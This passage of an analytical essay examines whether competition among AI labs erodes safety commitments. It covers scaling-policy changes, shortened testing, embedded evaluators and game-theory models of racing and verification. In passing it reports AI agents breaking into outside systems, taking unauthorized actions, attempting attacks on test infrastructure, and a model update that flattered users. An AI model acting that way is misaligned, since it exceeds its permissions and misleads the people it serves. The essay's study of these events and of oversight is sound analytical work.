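| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
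| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Critics of the race worry most about the situation in the last row. The policy does not mention it separately, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that its commitments do not cover.

Anthropic's decision is the best documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its word. He thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but is not wrong.

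Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials end, stronger models are available. The US government had also turned against regulation. Some of the security that the old policy seemed to require may be more than any single company can provide, since the research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable governments "currently not possible". A developer with no rivals would also have faced the testing and security problems, and might have rewritten its policy.

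Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy in anticipation of pressure. There is no known case since February in which the old policy would have forced a pause and the new one let Anthropic continue. Anthropic has also strengthened some provisions. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The February version's main features were still in force in December.

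### Earlier releases and shorter tests

Release dates show what a company did, beyond the intentions stated in its policies, and there is good evidence that rivals affect them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". That spring, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Google's Gemini models, told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models more often to keep up with the industry.

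Developers can release products sooner without testing them less, but they have sometimes published safety documents after the product. Six days after Altman's post, OpenAI released its research agent, Deep Research, to its highest-paying subscribers. It published the safety report more than three weeks later, as it prepared to offer the agent to more people. OpenAI did not say whether Deep Research was among the releases it had brought forward.

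Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page safety document 22 days later. A fuller version followed after another 12 days. Google had promised governments that it would report on the safety of its major models. 60 British politicians later signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing it of breaking that promise. Google said the March version was experimental and that it had tested the model before release.

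Competition probably explains why Google released the model when it did, but it may not explain the delay in publishing the report. Google had also released Gemini 2.0 Flash without a full report, so the delay looks more like a habit than a response to one rival's move. Nor does a late report show that Google skipped any tests, which could only be checked against its internal test dates. For Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, Google published a safety document at launch and a separate report on severe risks.

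Reports of shortened testing address the question more directly. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to test new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports.

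The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. A company that releases a small improvement every few weeks can also reuse much of its earlier testing, unlike one that releases a large model after a year of work. The number of days spent on testing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were run, how well they worked and how much the model had changed.

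The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI shortened its testing of GPT-4o to one week. OpenAI released the model one day before Google's annual developer conference in 2024, which makes this the case that most closely links shortened testing to a rival's plans. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that year that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners. If OpenAI's internal records support the family's allegation, this would be a clear case of a developer cutting safety to beat a rival.

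A developer under pressure from a rival can still publish its safety report on time. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 was well received. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later and published the model's safety report the same day. As with Google, the report's date does not show how thorough the tests were.

### An update that flattered its users

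On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT praise bad ideas, endorse users' doubts and encourage their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but none of the tests that could stop a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it.

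The OpenAI case is better evidence that developers can harm a product by optimising for user approval than that competition makes them do it. A company competing for users has a reason to give them what they approve of, but a monopolist selling subscriptions would have much the same reason, and OpenAI did not mention any rival. It would help to know whether OpenAI gave user ratings more weight when ChatGPT was losing market share.

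OpenAI corrected this fault within days because users could see it and complained publicly. After the failed update, the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials went well. Public complaints were less help with milder flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people protested at losing the older model's warmth that the company restored it for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

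### Releases that developers held back

Developers sometimes delay models that are ready to sell, despite competition. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. An Anthropic executive called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

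Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The June release came only about two months after the April announcement, so he was presumably including time before the announcement.

Restricting Mythos probably cost Anthropic sales, but caution may not have been the only reason for doing it. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might want to limit access anyway. The announcement also advertised how powerful the model was. More importantly, Anthropic was not under much pressure from rivals. Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when Anthropic released it, according to The Next Web. The case shows that a leader will sometimes wait, but not that a company would wait while a rival was selling an equally capable model.

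The company's restraint also had limits that month. On June 5 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading labs but did not offer to pause alone, and four days later it released Fable 5.

OpenAI held back more of its work that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It postponed its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring systems also use about 20% as much computing power as running the models they monitor.

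The delay coincided with better test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while the new model, Astra, never did. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and announced four days later that it would release Astra soon.

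Anthropic had also paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

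These pauses are the best evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI disclosed its pause in early August, and Anthropic did not disclose its own until around September 1, so OpenAI had no public assurance that its closest competitor would slow down too. It may have had a private one, since the companies were talking to each other about safety by late summer. Both companies had also just had embarrassing accidents, and continuing as before could have led to lawsuits, government action or another break-in. A developer that pauses after an accident is reacting to a danger everyone can see, but critics of the race worry more about dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

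Anthropic's latest delay did not follow an accident of that kind. The company said on November 30 that it had postponed training its next model partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

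Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which gave it another reason to act. The rise suggests that investors do not always punish caution, although AI stocks had fallen after Amodei's September proposal. One day's trading in a stock listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence. The company had also just raised more than $100 billion, and OpenAI's growth had reportedly stalled, so this was an unusually easy time to wait.

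### More paperwork, middling grades

Developers now publish far more about safety than they did in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts with the backing of about 30 countries, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that most of these efforts were voluntary, with limited evidence of how well they work in practice.

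The documents have also grown longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 60 pages to whether models might act against the company's wishes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached one of its public goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal and graded itself, but it is a concrete achievement from a year of intense competition.

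Developers are producing more safety documentation, but the law requires much of it, so the increase does not show that competition is harmless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, defines the risks it covers by reference to California and European law. To test the effect of competition fairly, researchers would need to compare these reports with those of similar developers not covered by such laws, and check whether safeguards had improved along with the documentation.

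The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an extreme catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each risen by a third of a grade since July, although the panel and the questions had also changed.

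Anthropic and OpenAI, which constantly had to raise money, received the highest grades, while Google and Meta, which could pay for AI with advertising profits, received lower ones. This does not fit a simple story in which commercial pressure makes a company careless. But the companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic's founders chose safety as the company's purpose, and the index gives more credit to companies that publish more. Comparing one company with another cannot show how either would behave with fewer rivals.

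### Records that would settle it

The most useful data would cover the same company before and after a rival's release. For each model, the developer would record how long it tested the finished version, how many people and how much computing power it used for testing, and which planned tests it dropped. An outside researcher could then look for changes after the release. Preferably the release would be one that surprised the industry, as DeepSeek's did, because a developer that expected it might have started hurrying beforehand.

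Labs also change how long they test for reasons other than competition, so a researcher needs a comparison group. Suppose a lab cuts its testing from 40 days to 25 after a rival releases a better model. Over the same months, a lab that sells to different customers cuts its testing from 40 days to 35. Better automation could explain 5 of the first lab's 15 lost days, leaving 10 that the rival's release may have caused. The researcher would also count the serious faults that each lab missed. If the first lab missed no more than before, losing those 10 days may not have made its model less safe.

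Safety spending also needs to be tracked over time. OpenAI's figure of 20% for monitoring is valuable, but it covers only one moment. If the company published it every quarter, outsiders could see whether it fell when Google or Anthropic moved ahead. Total safety spending would not be enough, because it can rise every year while spending on capability research grows several times as fast.

Even with complete records, researchers might need years to reach a clear answer, since the leading labs release only a few major models a year. Internal messages could help sooner. If documents from the Raine case show why OpenAI chose GPT-4o's release date, they could reveal more about that decision than any published safety report.

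The right remedy depends on the answer. If developers shorten safety tests mainly when a rival is close, a rule that binds all of them would remove the cause. If they shorten tests just as much when they are well ahead, each company is ignoring risks even without a race, and liability or compulsory testing would address that more directly than an agreement on the pace of development.

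## Can rivals check one another, and would outsiders undo an agreement?

A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and whether a company outside the agreement is about to overtake them all. Most people who doubt a joint slowdown could last worry about one of these two things.

Unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which could change speed at any time, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* advance at full speed and decide only when to stop. They cannot restart. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is advancing, and it ends both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leading firm has advanced.

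### How far two firms go

A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some proportion, but risks losing all of them. It wants to continue as long as the percentage its own progress adds to its profit each year exceeds the annual hazard rate of disaster. If its progress adds 50% a year, it will accept a hazard rate of up to 50% a year, which means a 39% chance of disaster within a year.

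This comparison sets an upper limit on how far the firms develop the technology. Suppose the hazard has just caught up with the growth in profit while both firms are racing. If one firm stops, the other sees it at once. The second firm would now lose more from the added danger than it would gain in profit by going further, even against a rival that has stopped, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows it can stop without falling behind. The same holds for more than two firms if they can all see one another.

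In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the last firm to stop goes at least as far as a monopolist would. This follows from their assumption that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress.

One of the paper's examples shows how dangerous these limits can be. In it, a firm's own progress raises the value of its product by 30% a year, and a one-year lead gives a firm 73% of the market. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas.

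| Stopping point | Years of progress | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms jointly | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profit by 80% a year. Of this, 30 percentage points come from a better product and 50 from customers it takes from its rival. The 50 points are business stealing, which the firms would ignore if they decided together. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these numbers, both firms stop at the upper limit. They can see each other perfectly and coordinate successfully, but they stop two and a half years later than they would both like.

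The limits depend partly on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot restart, which may not hold for real developers. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning this summer lasted two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the threat of a new race could lead them to stop earlier, but threats could also keep a race going past the upper limit.

The other assumption is that the danger ends when the firms stop. If existing models remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further. A firm then stops when its profit growth falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. Suppose the hazard is rising by five percentage points a year and the discount rate is 10%. A firm stops if progress adds less than 25% a year to its profit when the hazard is 10%, but only if progress adds less than about 8%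 when the hazard is 50%. Firms that already face a high hazard have less future profit to protect, so they are less willing to stop.

### When the news arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a random delay passes before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped first loses business and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

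In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and the hazard rate is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm is worth 10 years of current profit if both stop and 1.2 years if both race forever. Racing is worth so little that a firm gains by stopping even if its rival is slow to respond. Endless racing is self-enforcing only if the rival's average delay in responding is more than 15 years.

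The critical delay is much shorter for impatient firms that lose little when a rival advances. If the hazard is 55%, the discount rate 50% and the loss from a rival's progress 10% a year, the delay is about seven months. Developers that depend on investors may be closer to this case.

When news travels quickly, the firms stop, but each prefers to stop second. They go past the upper limit while each waits for the other, but only by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

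### Trust and its three zones

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop given a good reason. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops. They call such a firm "crazy", but a lab whose leaders thought the danger was tiny would behave the same way. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. With medium trust, willing firms stop at once in one equilibrium and never stop in another. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to hold out, so two willing firms seldom race forever. The table gives the boundaries for the main example, calculated from the paper's formulas.

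| Average delay in noticing a stop | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 6 months | Below 8% | None | Above 8% |
| 1 month | Below 5% | None | Above 5% |

If the delay is two years and each firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to be willing, the chance that two willing firms both race forever is at most 4%. The required trust is low because the assumed danger is so great. At a hazard of 55% a year and a delay of six months, the required trust is 23% instead of 8%.

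Better monitoring can at first make early stopping harder. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, and each puts the chance that the other is willing at about 8%. Either could secretly continue until it had proof that its rival had stopped. If proof takes four years, continuing is too dangerous, so each firm stops on the planned day. If proof takes two years, waiting for it is better for both firms, and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months, because a willing rival will then follow soon enough. An inspection scheme only somewhat better than none could therefore make an agreement less stable.

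### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down (Amodei). On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also uses the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

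OpenAI followed on November 16 with four outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic.

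| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed scope, including some unreleased models and training records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what its staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Yes, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
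| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not keep that promise. Safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", though it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

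OpenAI's arrangements expire unless the company renews them. No law requires Anthropic to continue its arrangement either. Before Anthropic published its terms, the critic Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also pointed to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

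Both points would be serious if METR were supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something. They matter less if METR's job is to inform others, because a company that expelled its evaluators would warn its rivals, as North Korea warned the world when it expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002. But a company could also let an arrangement expire quietly, and its rivals would learn much less from that.

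### Would a rival find out in time?

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic shows how long it can take for a developer's faster progress to become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the assessment, reports that METR had access to internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis of test scores, the faster trend began after October 2025, about a year before METR reported it.

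METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival that depended on METR for this news would have waited 16 weeks, about a fifth of Gan's takeoff period.

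The measurement is also imprecise. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If Anthropic had promised to return to its earlier pace but had worked at 1.5 times that pace, this method might not have detected the breach.

The redactions are a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company concerned about safety could reasonably worry about this, but a company with a lead would also benefit from withholding the information. Rivals need evidence about Anthropic's research to decide whether to slow down, and some of that evidence could help them advance their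 own research faster.

OpenAI's terms leave a larger gap. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a company that uses AI to build better AI uses those models first. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a competitor. In September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but it would be a serious weakness if assessors found that OpenAI had broken an agreement on speed.

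A rival could not yet learn of a speed-up through either arrangement in time for it to matter, and neither company set up its arrangement for that purpose. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of verifying promises to slow down is premature anyway, because developers make few claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. For example, an outsider could check the claim "We will not start this training run before March" but not "We will proceed carefully."

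Inspectors can check a narrow claim without learning much else. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need to know the missile's design. By contrast, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

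METR could provide something similar because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could tell each company within days whether the other had kept to an agreed date or computing limit, without revealing anything else. But METR works in each lab by invitation, whereas the missile inspectors worked for the other side. Unless the government required a shared auditor, using one would also raise the antitrust problem that Felstead describes.

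### Developers outside the agreement

Even perfect inspection would cover only the companies that agreed to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm with an equally advanced rival that never stops is worth 0.7 years of current profit if it stops and 1.2 years if it keeps racing. People who argue that a slowdown would hand the lead to China reason the same way. They say American labs would give up business and influence, and someone else would build the dangerous systems anyway.

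Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of the argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has likewise stressed the need to "slow geopolitical rivals". His company would benefit from lighter rules at home, but whether the argument holds depends on how far behind the outsiders are and whether they would keep developing AI, not on his motives.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Supporters of pacing say the leading developers can use those months for safety work. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for this work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI" (Amodei).

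Suppose the companies in an agreement are six months ahead and halve their speed, while an outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after 12 months. By then the leaders have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six extra months for safety work. If they had stopped completely, the outsider would have caught up after six months, and they would still have gained six months. However much the leaders slow down, the time they gain before the outsider catches up equals their original lead.

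By interpolation from Gan's figures, a six-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario from 75% to about 60%. But that assumes everyone benefits from the new safety knowledge. If the outsider later reaches the same capability and takes fewer precautions, the leaders will have only delayed the danger. The leaders would need to publish their safety methods, even if that helps competitors, and the outsider would still have to choose to use them.

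The leaders could gain more than six months if the outsiders slowed down too. That might happen without any agreement, because outsiders who catch up partly by studying the leaders' models and papers would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. However, Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any national advantage short-lived. If they are right, racing would not protect the lead either, and better security would help more than speed.

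Chinese intentions matter as much as Chinese capability. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe, an American slowdown would be less damaging than Trump's slogan implies. Relying on this for long would be risky, because AI progress is harder to track than the number of planes or missiles, and the Chinese government could change its mind after seeing what American models can do.

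A domestic company that refuses to sign is easier to deal with, since Congress could bind it by law. A private pact could not bind it, and the company would gain customers from the signatories. A limit on future training would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an agreement would have to take effect before anyone openly published a model with a dangerous ability.

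### Chips and a hotline

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to keep outsiders behind. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has not tightened the limits steadily. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case instead of normally refusing them. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

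The controls slow research less than they reduce computing power. In Gan's model, halving an outsider's compute would slow its research by only about 30%. Even so, if the outsider in the example moved at 70% of full speed while the leaders moved at 50%, it would need 30 months to catch up instead of 12, and the leaders would gain 15 extra months instead of six. If the leaders also moved at 70%, the outsider would never catch up.

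Smuggling, computing power rented in other countries and China's own chip industry weaken this effect. The controls could also make a later agreement harder, because Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back. But the United States could also use the controls to bargain, by offering more chips in return for inspections, as long as it has not already agreed to sell those chips.

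The US–China hotline for AI incidents, a 2026 initiative, is meant for accidents. If an AI agent escaped from a company's control and attacked foreign computers, a quick warning could keep the other government from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But a hotline gives neither side proof of how fast the other's labs are moving. It also helps only if the other government answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

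### Signs that an agreement could hold

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research. That is too short to reduce the danger much, but it would be an easy first test of whether outside evaluators can verify that a company follows such a rule. METR could record when training ended and when researchers first used the model to improve its successor, then publish both dates within a week. If OpenAI adopted the same rule and outside evaluators confirmed both companies' dates for several models in a row, each company would have evidence that it could check the other.

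Keeping to a limit would be a harder test for a company that had fallen behind, since a lab with the best model gives up little by doing so. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept to a limit for months after the other had released a clearly better model, that would be much stronger evidence than anything either has done so far. If an evaluator promptly reported a breach and the other labs sped up only until the offender complied, that would also show that the threat that supports pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can work in practice.

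The most useful evidence on whether outsiders would undo an agreement would be how the gap between them and the leaders changes once the leaders slow down. If the American labs halved their speed and Chinese developers were advancing independently, a six-month gap would shrink by about half a month every month. If it stayed near six months, the Chinese developers would probably be relying on the leaders' progress or slowing down for reasons of their own, and the American slowdown could last much longer than six months.
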